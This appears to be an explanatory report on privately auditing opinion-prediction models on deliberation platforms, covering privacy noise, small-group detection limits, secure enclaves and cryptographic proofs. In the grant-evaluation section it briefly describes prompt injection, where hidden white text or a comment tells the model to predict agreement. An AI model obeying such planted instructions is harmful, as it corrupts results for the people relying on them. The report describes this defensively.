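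The method works because a differentially private score hardly depends on any single vote, so the operator can't fit its model to individual votes. But the mathematical guarantee is weak for a test set as small as a deliberation's. For n independently sampled held-out votes and a total ε equal to τ, the paper bounds the probability that the error rate on those votes differs from the true rate by τ or more at

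6 × e^(−τ²n).

With 2,000 votes and τ = 0.05, this is 4 per cent. The auditor could therefore be fairly confident that the two rates were within 5 percentage points of each other, but only by keeping ε to 0.05 across all the tests. Even a single count would then have noise of 1.4 points. With τ = 0.02, the formula gives a probability above 1, which is no guarantee. At the scale of a deliberation, noise slows this kind of tuning but doesn't rule it out.

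The operator could also exploit the noise by getting scores for 50 versions of its model and publishing the best, which could easily look 8 points better than it was. The auditor should therefore retest the chosen version on votes that weren't used to choose it. Both this test and Thresholdout require someone other than the operator to hold the votes, because an operator that has them can tune its model on them without asking for a score.

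## Can an auditor still find errors that affect a small group?

In an audit of 2,000 people, privacy noise at ε = 1 barely affects the overall error rate. A group of 40 is harder to audit because chance alone can move its error rate by several percentage points, and the same noise is larger relative to the group's smaller count. Before using any privacy budget on such a group, the auditor can calculate the minimum detectable gap, which is the smallest difference in error rates that the audit is likely to find.

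### The minimum detectable gap

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the number of people an auditor needs to detect a gap of a given size between two groups. If the number of people is fixed, the auditor can use the same formula to find the smallest gap they can detect.

Suppose the model is wrong about a share p of all participants, and each of the n members of a group has one held-out vote. The group's error rate then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n from chance alone. The Laplace noise on the number of wrong predictions has a variance of 2/ε², which becomes 2/(εn)² after dividing by n. If there are enough other participants to make their error rate almost certain, the standard error of the gap between the two error rates is the square root of the sum of these two variances.

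An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm reports a gap only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of clearing that bar, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So

minimum detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 2/(εn)²).

For a model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the gaps in percentage points are:

| Members of the group | No noise | ε = 1 for this count | ε = 0.1 for this count |
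|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

An auditor ends up with ε = 0.1 per count by splitting a total of 1 equally among ten overlapping counts.

Small groups are hard to audit even with exact figures. In a group of 40, the model's error rate would have to reach 38 per cent, against 20 per cent for everyone else, before the audit was likely to detect the difference. The audit would miss a 10-point gap about two times in three. With ε = 0.1, reliable detection is impossible because it would require a gap of 100 points, and an error rate of 20 per cent can rise by only 80.

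Noise matters less as groups grow, because its variance falls with the square of the group size, n, while the sampling variance falls only with n. The two variances are equal when ε is about 3.5/√n, or 0.56 for a group of 40 and 0.11 for a group of 1,000. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) likewise states that noise is larger relative to a group when the group makes up a smaller share of the data.

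Researchers have found gaps elsewhere that are both above and below these limits. In Pew's survey, Facebook users with many listed interests were 17 points more likely than users with few to call their listed interests accurate, and an audit could find a gap that large in a group of about 45 people. The accuracy of Park and colleagues' simulations differed by 5.2 points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups. With one vote per person, an audit would need about 460 people in the smaller group to find that gap.

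The formula assumes that the group's size is public. If the size is secret, the operator must add noise to it too, and the gaps grow. The formula also treats votes as independent and uses a normal approximation. It calculates the variance from the overall error rate rather than the group's higher one, so the 18 points for a group of 40 should be nearer 19.

To measure how often the model misses a disagreement, the auditor can use only the votes of people who disagreed. If 17 per cent of votes are disagreements, a group of 200 supplies 34 usable votes, and the smallest detectable gap without noise rises from 8 points to 19. Any gap the regulator tolerates also adds to the detectable gap. If the regulator accepts gaps of up to 5 points, the true gap in a group of 40 must reach about 23 points before an audit is likely to establish that it is too large.

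### When a handful of people decide the result

In the median Polis conversation, a 5 per cent minority has 17 members, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many bad outcomes a group that small must have before chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The paper studies unfavourable decisions by classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to wrong predictions because each prediction is either right or wrong.

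If the model is wrong about 30 per cent of all participants, an auditor needs at least six wrong predictions in a group of ten as evidence that the model does worse for that group. At 40 per cent the auditor needs eight, and at 50 per cent nine. At 90 per cent, the group needs at least 35 members, even if the model is wrong about all of them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for groups so small that no result could count as evidence.

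For a group of 17 people and an overall error rate of 20 per cent, an exact calculation sets the threshold at eight wrong predictions. To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching that threshold, the model's error rate for the group must be 54 per cent, which is 34 points above the overall rate. The approximate formula gives a gap of 27 points, so it underestimates the gap needed for groups this small.

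Many auditors skip such calculations and flag any gap above a fixed limit, such as 10 points. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a data set about US criminal defendants, by splitting the data at random 20 times. For one small group, the fixed limit flagged a gap in roughly half of the splits, whereas their own test gave the same answer every time. In large groups, the fixed limit missed gaps that were too consistent to be chance.

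### How many more people a private audit needs

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, calculated how much more data an auditor needs when the results are noisy. They focused on social media audits, particularly those testing whether a platform's algorithm shows job adverts unequally to equally qualified men and women.

In this design, the auditor recruits people whose gender and qualifications it knows, then sends the platform a list of them and a test advert. The platform uses its algorithm to score how relevant the advert is to each person, counts the people at each score, adds Laplace noise to every count and returns the noisy counts. The auditor then uses these counts to compare the groups.

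Let α be the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, |A| the number of groups, |Y| the number of possible scores and δ the accepted risk of error. The number of people needed in each group is

- without noise: (2/α²) × ln(2|A||Y|/δ)
- with noise: (8/α²) × ln(3|A||Y|/δ).

With two groups, 100 possible scores, a tolerance of 20 points and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it. Noise increases the number about fourfold for typical settings, and Imana and colleagues prove that the increase never exceeds a factor of 6.34.

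The fourfold increase in sample size is an upper bound that results from the method of proof. To keep the total error in each group's figure below 10 points, the proof allows 5 points for sampling and 5 for noise. Halving the sampling allowance quadruples the sample required. At ε = 1, noise in a group of 1,879 is typically less than a tenth of a point, so most of the noise allowance is unused. The formula does not include ε, so the bound is the same for any ε above α/2, which is 0.1 here.

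The formula for the minimum detectable gap gives a more useful estimate for an auditor testing a single error rate. Finding a 20-point gap takes 32 people without noise, 41 at ε = 1 and 215 at ε = 0.1, which is nearly seven times as many as without noise. This is consistent with the proof because Imana and colleagues start from 450 people, and noise matters less in a group that large.

Their encouraging conclusion depends on being able to recruit enough people. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can easily find 1,879 women. Even if the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong", their formula requires 1,097 people in each group, more than three times the total number of participants in the median Polis conversation. An auditor also can't add outsiders afterwards to reach that number, because the audit covers only predictions about the deliberation's participants.

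Imana and colleagues have not tried the design on a real platform. They also assume that the platform runs its real algorithm and reports the counts honestly, which they call a strong assumption.

### Small groups can lose both privacy and accuracy

Differential privacy gives everyone the same guarantee at a given ε, but small groups can be less protected in practice. The clearest evidence comes from models that companies train on personal data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) used membership attacks, which try to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular person was in its training data. Across six real data sets and one synthetic one, the smallest groups were consistently the most exposed.

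Their explanation is that each member of a small group supplies a larger share of what the model learns about that group. Under simplifying assumptions, the trace a person leaves is inversely proportional to the group's size, so someone in a group of 20 leaves a trace 50 times as large as someone in a group of 1,000.

Training with differential privacy made most attacks little better than guessing, but it also cut accuracy very unevenly. For some groups, the model was right less than 5 per cent of the time. In the COMPAS data at ε = 5, accuracy fell by up to 49 points for one small group, white defendants with a favourable outcome on record, and that group still did not get the protection that the other groups had. Suleymanov and colleagues call this a "compounded disadvantage". The people who lose out therefore need not belong to a disadvantaged minority.

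Noise in training does not always do such damage. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* reproduces a test on US census data in which a neural network trained at ε = 0.1 was 84.0 per cent accurate, against 84.1 per cent without the noise, and the difference in how it treated the groups hardly changed. However, overall accuracy can stay high even when accuracy for a small group falls. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) also found larger differences in privacy risk between groups than earlier tests had, including in models trained with differential privacy.

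All these results concern noise added during training, not noise added to an audit's results. They would apply to an operator that trained its prediction model on participants' votes with differential privacy. The training noise could then cause errors about a small group, and the noise in the audit could hide them. An operator that only prompts a ready-made model with a participant's text avoids the errors caused by training noise.

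Suleymanov and colleagues warn that gaps between groups sometimes narrowed under privacy protections only because the model got worse for everyone. That warning applies to any audit, so an auditor should publish each group's error rate as well as the gap. Otherwise, an operator could pass by making its predictions worse for the majority.

### Searching through combinations of traits

An auditor who looks at one trait at a time can overlook a badly served group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it looks fair on each trait separately, but it rejects every black woman.

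The same pattern could go unnoticed in predicted opinions. Suppose a conversation has equal numbers of young renters, young owners, older renters and older owners. If the model is wrong about 40 per cent of the young renters, 40 per cent of the older owners and nobody else, its error rate is 20 per cent for each of young people, older people, renters and owners.

An auditor who checks combinations of traits quickly runs out of data or privacy budget. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 full combinations, and most would be empty in a conversation of 332 people. The auditor can use larger groups by ignoring some traits, for example by counting all young renters whatever their religion. But each participant then belongs to 1,024 overlapping groups. Splitting a privacy budget of ε = 1 equally among those groups adds Laplace noise of about 1,450 to each count of wrong predictions. Gaussian noise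 would be about 160, which is still about half the number of participants.

Kearns and colleagues found that the number of groups is a smaller statistical problem when the auditor can read the data, because the required sample size grows only in proportion to the number of traits. The computation is harder. They proved that no fast method is likely to find the worst-treated group in every case, although ordinary machine-learning methods did well on real data with 18 protected traits.

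The measure detects errors in large groups better than in small ones, because it multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. A 40-point gap for 5 per cent of participants scores the same as a 4-point gap for half of them. The auditor also has to limit which groups the search covers. The participants whom the model got wrong form a group with an error rate of 100 per cent, so every imperfect model would fail a test that included that group.

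The more groups an auditor tests, the greater the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 26 separate groups at the usual 5 per cent level and the model predicts all of them equally well, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one will appear to be predicted worse. Dividing the 5 per cent by 26 lowers the overall risk to about 5 per cent, but it raises the smallest detectable gap for a group of 40 from 18 points to 25, even with no added noise.

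Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) measured this trade-off in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* by simulating audits of 1,000 people in 26 groups of about 38. They tested whether each group's disparity exceeded a tolerance. One test was cautious and suited to formal findings, while others were more sensitive and suited to early warnings. All the tests used the same standard adjustment for the number of groups.

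When every group was exactly at the tolerance, so any flag was false, the cautious test flagged at least one group in 5 per cent of audits and the most sensitive test did so in 90 per cent. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, the cautious test found 19 per cent of those groups and the most sensitive test found 58 per cent. On average, 4 per cent of the cautious test's flags were false, compared with 16 per cent for the most sensitive test.

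For a model with an error rate of 20 per cent, a quarter of a standard deviation is 10 percentage points. So a cautious auditor of groups this size would miss about four in five problems that large. The simulations included no privacy noise. The sensitive test is reasonable for deciding which groups to study further, but an auditor who published its flags as findings would often wrongly accuse the operator.

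An auditor could search for errors more efficiently by choosing each question based on earlier answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes such a method for finding the largest difference in a model's outputs between any two groups. But groups on a deliberation platform may hold different opinions, so different predictions are not evidence of a mistake. The auditor would still need held-out responses to check the predictions against.

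### Missing labels and hidden cells

The auditor can test a group only if somebody knows who belongs to it. Operators often don't ask about religion or ethnicity, and participants may decline to answer. Singh et al. and Tang et al. both leave the problem of missing group labels unsolved.

An auditor could infer group labels from names, postcodes or writing, but wrong labels shrink the measured gap in error rates between groups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants belong to a religious minority, and the model is wrong about 40 per cent of them and 20 per cent of everyone else. With correct labels, the gap is 20 points, which is above the 16 points that an audit of 50 people can detect without noise.

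Suppose the auditor guesses membership from names. The guess correctly picks out 40 of the 50 members but also includes 38 other people, who make up 4 per cent of the majority. The model's error rate is 30 per cent among these 78 people and 20 per cent among the rest. The apparent gap is 10 points, which is too small to detect because the smallest detectable gap for a group of 78 is 13 points. The majority is so large that mislabelling a small share of it is enough to hide the problem.

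The example assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to prediction mistakes. If a language model infers the labels from what participants wrote, the members it misses may be the untypical ones, whose opinions the prediction model also gets wrong. The gap would then shrink further.

Asking participants about their traits is better. In Imana and colleagues' design, volunteers tell the auditor their own traits, so the platform does not have to collect them. But the auditor still sends the platform a separate list for each group, and an operator that received a list of 40 names could guess what those people had in common. An independent party could hold the trait labels instead, as long as the operator never saw the groups separately.

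Even when the labels exist, rules against publishing small counts can exclude the small groups an auditor needs to check. Tang and colleagues left six groups of women out of one COMPAS analysis, including Hispanic women under 25, because each had fewer than eight members. They did so for statistical reasons, but a rule against publishing small counts would leave readers knowing just as little about those women.

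Disclosure rules can also remove the strongest evidence. On a strict reading of OpenSAFELY's rule, the operator could publish the error count for the minority of 17 only if it were eight or nine. An auditor could treat any count of eight or more as evidence of a problem, but the operator would withhold every count from ten upwards. If the model's true error rate for the group were 60 per cent, the chance of a publishable count would be only about 27 per cent.

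If the operator added noise at ε = 1 instead of requiring a minimum count, it could publish any of these results, and the published number of wrong predictions would typically be off by 1.4.

### Making a small group easier to audit

Choosing the groups before the audit begins uses less of the privacy budget and produces fewer false alarms. An auditor who names three groups in advance can test them at a far less strict significance level than one who searches through hundreds, but won't look for errors in groups they didn't think to name. To look for those errors too, the auditor could search for affected groups in one half of the participants and test those groups in the other half. Each person is in only one half, so both halves can use the full privacy budget. But splitting reduces a group of 40 to 20, and at ε = 1 the smallest detectable gap rises from 20 points to 32.

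The auditor can also divide the budget unequally. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor who divides a fixed budget among several statistics, each of which becomes easier to test as its share grows. For two overlapping groups of 40 and 1,000 people and a total budget of ε = 1, an equal split gives a smallest detectable gap of 27 points for the small group and 3.6 for the large one. Giving the small group nine tenths of the budget changes these to 21 and 5.3, which is worthwhile if the small group is the main concern. No split can bring the small group's gap below 18 points, the limit with no noise. The small group's extra budget should come from other counts rather than a higher total, because members of small groups are often the easiest to identify.

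The operator could instead release only whether the group's error rate passed a limit, but without noise, even that can expose someone. If an outsider knows that the model was wrong about four of nine members in a group of ten, and the operator announces that it was wrong about at least five of the ten, the outsider learns that it was wrong about the last one. Comparing a noisy count with the limit avoids this, but for a single group it has no advantage over publishing the noisy count, because it uses as much of the privacy budget and doesn't show the auditor the size of the gap.

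When many groups overlap, the sparse vector technique, on which Thresholdout relies, can detect smaller gaps than separate counts can. It compares each group's count of wrong predictions with a limit, after adding noise to both. The privacy loss depends on how many groups pass the limit, not on how many the auditor tests. With ε = 1, the standard version has an error of about 6 wrong predictions per comparison, however many groups it checks before it flags one and stops. If the operator instead published separate counts for 26 overlapping groups, each count would have noise of about 37. In a group of 40, the technique could detect a gap of about 48 points, before any allowance for the number of groups, while separate counts could not detect a gap of any size.

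A group may pass such a test because it has no problem or because it is too small for the test to detect one, so the auditor should publish the smallest gap the test could detect next to the result. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies tests that check whether a tolerance has been breached as results arrive, which lets an auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But in a private audit, each extra look at the data would normally use up some of the privacy budget.

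The remaining remedies add data. For a group of 40 and a model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, they change the minimum detectable gap as follows, in percentage points:

| Data | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 members, one vote each | 18 | 20 | 100 |
| 80 members, one vote each | 13 | 13 | 51 |
| 40 members, 30 votes each | 5 | 11 | 99 |
| Ten deliberations with 40 members each, noise added to each count | 6 | 6 | 32 |
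| Ten deliberations with 40 members each, counts combined before adding noise | 6 | 6 | 11 |

The row with 30 votes per member assumes that the model's true error rate varies between members with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the operator protects all of a member's votes together rather than each vote separately.

Recruiting more members helps at every noise level, but they have to join before the deliberation ends, or the operator will have made no predictions about them. Singh and colleagues advise against recruiting equal numbers from each group. The most efficient split is in proportion to how much the outcome varies within each group. If the auditor expects error rates of 40 per cent in the minority and 15 per cent elsewhere, about 58 per cent of the places in a follow-up survey should go to the minority. With 200 places, that means 116 people, and a small minority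 may not have that many.

Asking the same 40 people about more statements is cheaper and works very well without noise, but it barely helps at ε = 0.1. The noise must hide each person's whole contribution, and its size depends on the number of people, not the number of votes. The result also applies only to the tested statements. If the model mispredicts the group's views on one subject and all 30 statements are about another, more votes will not reveal the error.

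Combining deliberations is the most powerful remedy in the table, provided that the group and the model are the same in each. An auditor who doubts this can give earlier results less weight. Ferrara and colleagues' method for small groups allows this because it starts from a prior, a set of assumptions that can include past results. Suppose the model was wrong about 24 of 60 members in earlier deliberations and 5 of 20 in the latest. The latest figures alone give an error rate of 25 per cent. Counting everyone equally gives 36 per cent, and counting each earlier member as a quarter of a person gives 31 per cent. The weight is a judgment, so the auditor should fix it before seeing the latest result. If the operator has replaced its model since the earlier deliberations, it could fairly object to counting them at all.

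If each operator adds its own noise, nobody has to share records, but the total includes noise from all ten. People who took part in several deliberations also lose some privacy in each. Adding noise only once, to the combined count, lowers the smallest detectable gap at ε = 0.1 from 32 points to 11. But the ten operators would then have to combine exact figures about the same small group, and each would need assurance that nobody else could read its figures.

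## How do secure enclaves let an audit run on data the auditor cannot see?

With a remote query, the auditor has to trust the operator to run the program as written and report the real result. With a secure enclave, the auditor relies less on the operator, because the hardware isolates the program from the machine's owner and signs a statement identifying the code that is running. Several operators could also send their figures about a small group to one enclave, which would add them up without revealing any operator's figures to the others.

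### Isolation, encrypted memory and attestation

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt the data to compute on them, so whoever controls the server can read them. With an enclave, the data stay encrypted in memory, and the processor decrypts them only inside the chip, with keys that the rest of the machine's software never receives. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this lets one company run the computer while the chip maker secures it and the customer controls the data.

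Some enclaves protect a single program, while others protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Intel's SGX is the first kind and its TDX is the second. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel is dropping SGX to concentrate on TDX. Virtual machines can run ordinary AI software with few changes. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that the user must trust everything in the virtual machine, including its operating system. An auditor therefore has more code to check.

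Remote attestation lets an auditor check remotely what code an enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the enclave's code, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The auditor sends a new random number, and the processor signs the number and the fingerprint together with a key built into the chip. The auditor then checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the fingerprint matches the agreed code, and that the number is the one just sent, since an old signed fingerprint could describe software that is no longer running. To know which program the fingerprint represents, the auditor needs the source code and instructions for building the program from it.

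### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to compare error rates between groups without seeing anyone's responses. The audit could run as follows:

1. The operator and the auditor agree on a program, here called the wrapper, and publish its fingerprint. The wrapper receives the data, runs the auditor's test, adds privacy noise and releases only the noisy totals.
2. The enclave starts the wrapper, which creates a public key for encrypting data and a private key for decrypting them. The private key never leaves the enclave. The processor signs a statement containing the wrapper's fingerprint and the public key.
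3. The operator checks the statement, then encrypts the prediction model, the material it uses to make predictions, the held-out responses and the participants' group labels, and sends them to the enclave.
4. The auditor makes the same check and sends encrypted test code, which defines the groups to compare and what counts as an error.
5. Inside the enclave, the model makes its predictions and the test compares them with the held-out responses.
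6. The enclave releases the noisy error rates with a signed record of the fingerprints of the wrapper, the model, the data and the test. It then shuts down and erases its memory.

The signed statement has to include the public key. Otherwise the machine's owner could substitute its own key and decrypt everything the operator and the auditor sent.

A remote query would reveal to the operator which groups the auditor suspects. Encrypting the test code hides this, but it also keeps the operator from checking that the test won't leak somebody's answers. The wrapper can prevent such leaks by limiting what the test may do. For example, it could show the test one participant at a time, stop it from storing anything between participants, and accept only a group name and a number from 0 to 1 for each person.

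Suppose a dishonest auditor wrote a test that returned 1 if the baker in the earlier example voted against the mayor, and 0 otherwise. The true total would be 0 or 1. At ε = 1 the wrapper would add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the auditor would learn little about the baker's vote.

### What a prototype cost

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that follows much of this sequence. The auditor first agrees with a regulator on the test code and data. The model's owner and the auditor then send their encrypted files to the enclave, which publishes a signed score in a public log. Users can later send questions to the model in an enclave and receive a signed record that the answers came from the model with that score. A deliberation platform could use the same method to show that its live predictions come from the model the auditor tested.

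The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. The researchers compressed the model to fit into the enclave's memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic messages. These are safety benchmarks for AI models, and none of them contains people's opinions. The main results, with text measured in tokens (words or parts of words), were:

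| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in the enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model on the same kind of processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the graphics processor, mostly because the enclave ran on an ordinary processor, which cost 22 times as much even without an enclave. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it doubled the cost because the host system used part of the machine, so the researchers had to rent a larger one.

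These prices are affordable for a deliberation, but the prototype's speed is a problem. The median Polis conversation has about 10,000 votes. If the auditor withheld each vote in turn and had the model predict it from 500 tokens of material, the model would process 5 million tokens. At the prototype's rates, that would cost $290 and take a month on one machine, compared with $6 and seven hours on the graphics processor.

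Compression would also change what the audit measures. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on the knowledge questions than the uncompressed one, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its lower precision and a difference in how much text the models could take in. If a platform used the full model, an audit of a compressed copy could report errors that participants never experienced. The compressed model's own score also varied between 48.6 and 52.6 per cent across set-ups, because it chose its words partly at random. To reproduce stored predictions exactly, an auditor would need to make the model repeat the same random choices.

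### What enclaves cost on graphics processors

Graphics processors with built-in enclaves largely remove the problems of speed and compression. Schnabl and colleagues predicted that such a system would cost as little as five times as much as an unprotected one, and later measurements show a much smaller overhead. Chrapek and colleagues found that the enclave on Nvidia's H100 reduced the rate at which a model processed text by 4 to 8 per cent.

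*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a speed loss of 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. They did not measure security, and their figures leave out the time needed to start the enclave and check its attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the speed loss on Nvidia's H200 was high for short inputs processed a few at a time, and fell as the inputs got longer and more of them were processed together. An audit can submit thousands of predictions together, so its speed loss should be near the low end. A 3 per cent loss would add about 20 cents to the $6 job.

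If the auditor accepts the operator's stored predictions, the audit needs no graphics processor, because the enclave only compares two columns and counts the differences, which takes almost no computing power. But the auditor would have no evidence that the operator's model produced those predictions.

An operator that uses a commercial model over the internet may be unable to rerun it in an enclave, because the operator doesn't have a copy. The company that owns the model would have to run it in an enclave instead. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reports that Microsoft already offers such a service, with a public policy stating which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved. Anthropic has published a design for one.

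### A closer parallel in grant applications

Bicakci's own design is for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but an applicant who appeals needs evidence that the agency followed its declared procedure. This case resembles a deliberation audit more than a benchmark test does, because the model judges text that real people wrote.

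For each application, the enclave produces a signed and dated record containing the model's evaluation and fingerprints of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model, and the evaluation. The record also identifies the model and scoring rules. The agency publishes fingerprints of the approved versions beforehand, so an appeals board can check that the agency used them on the applicant's real text and that nobody changed the score afterwards. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved versions, because an agency that controls the list has a conflict of interest.

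In the clean-up step, Bicakci's system removes hidden text and records anything suspicious, because applicants might hide instructions to the model in their documents, for example in white text on a white background. Participants in a deliberation could similarly write a comment that tells the model to predict that everyone agrees with them. Such a record would also help an auditor notice if a platform's clean-up had deleted an ordinary comment that the model should have seen.

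Deliberation platforms could not copy the record unchanged, because it includes the model's output. On these platforms, the output would be a prediction of a participant's political opinion, so only that participant should receive it. Fingerprints can also reveal short records. Ten votes with three possible responses each have only 59,049 combinations, so anyone with the fingerprint of a participant's ten votes could calculate the fingerprint of every combination and find the match. Adding a long, secret random number to the votes before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

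Bicakci reports no tests of the design and cautions that attestation can show that the approved model scored the application, but not that the score was fair. A deliberation audit could establish more, because the program inside the enclave measures the model's errors. The audit's result would still depend on the quality of the responses it uses.

### Limits that better hardware would not remove

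An enclave can't verify that its input is true. If the operator has deleted the cases its model got wrong, the enclave will sign an error rate that is too low. In the Attestable Audits protocol, the auditor supplies the test data, so the model's owner can't do this. In a deliberation audit, the operator supplies the responses, so the auditor needs separate proof that they are genuine.

An enclave also doesn't make a revealing result safe to publish, which is why the wrapper adds noise.

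Everyone involved must also trust the maker of the hardware. Amazon made the prototype's hardware and also ran the computers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. But every extra enclave holds another copy of the data, and a flaw in any of them could expose participants' opinions.

### Weaknesses found in 2025 and 2026

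Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of current enclaves. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server and control of its operating system could use cheap equipment to defeat the latest enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. AMD says it plans no fix because its enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also treats such attacks as out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly the threat of physical access.

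The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another physical weakness, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026. On Intel's system, the researchers could read protected data and make an attacker-controlled machine pass attestation as a trusted one. Two months later, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two more weaknesses in AMD's enclaves, one of which also allows forged attestation.

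Other attacks don't require tampering with the hardware. Researchers say a dishonest cloud company can infer sensitive data from how a protected program uses the machine. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), says careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can redirect a connection to a compromised machine, because attestation shows which software is running but not where.

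The risk these weaknesses pose to an audit depends on who hosts the enclave. An operator already knows its participants' responses, so if it is the host, the main danger is that it forges the attestation and signs a false result. If the auditor is the host, the main danger is that it extracts people's opinions. A cloud company with no stake in the result is a better host than either, although its staff could still misuse their access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes protecting hardware against skilled attackers as a research problem that remains open.

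### Multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation splits the data between several computers instead of relying on special hardware. Suppose ten operators want to add up their models' errors about the same small group, and one operator has a count of 9. It picks two random numbers from 0 to 999, say 412 and 873, and chooses a third, 724, so that the sum of all three ends in 009. It sends one number to each of three servers. Even if two of the servers combine their numbers, they can't learn anything about the 9.

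The other operators do the same. Each server then publishes the total of the ten numbers it received. When the three totals are added together, the last three digits are the combined number of errors. The servers can jointly add noise to this number before anyone sees it. The operators have to trust that the three servers won't all pool their numbers, so independent organisations should run them. With this simple method, the operators must also trust each server to add correctly.

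Addition is easy this way, but running a language model is hard. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first system tested on a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes to generate each token. At that speed, 10,000 one-token predictions would take about 35 days. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would run 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal. The computers would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token.

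### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The operator publishes fingerprints of its model and its table of responses, announces an error rate, and attaches a proof that this model and this table produce that rate. The auditor can check the proof without trusting a chip maker. But the operator has to run the auditor's test itself, so it learns which groups the auditor is interested in.

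Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that such proofs still took too much computation to be practical for large language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a measured time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, to prove one run of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a much faster check, but it reveals some of the model's weights and internal values. The internal values depend on what a participant wrote, so the method would need further protection in a deliberation audit.

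By November 2026, full proofs were much faster too. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second, while Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a 32-billion-parameter model and FlashProve, another new system, takes 0.56. Some of the improvement comes from better hardware. Sable does not yet hide the data, but FlashProve does.

If FlashProve's rate held for a model with 8 billion parameters, proving the 5 million tokens in the earlier example would take about six hours, compared with two weeks at zkLLM's rate. The estimate is rough because FlashProve's figure comes from a different kind of model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It also depends on powerful hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens on ordinary processors took between 104 and 526 seconds for versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.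 Still, an auditor can wait overnight for a result, so proofs are now feasible for an audit of this size.

| | Secure enclave | Multiparty computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can hide | Responses and model from the auditor, and test code from the operator | Each party's data from the others | Responses and model from the auditor |
| Whom the parties must trust | The chip maker and whoever has access to the machine | Enough of the computers' owners not to pool their data | Nobody for the calculation, if the proof system is sound |
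| Can it run a large language model? | Yes, with a loss of a few per cent on graphics processors | Only very slowly | Yes, but proving takes much more computing than running the model |

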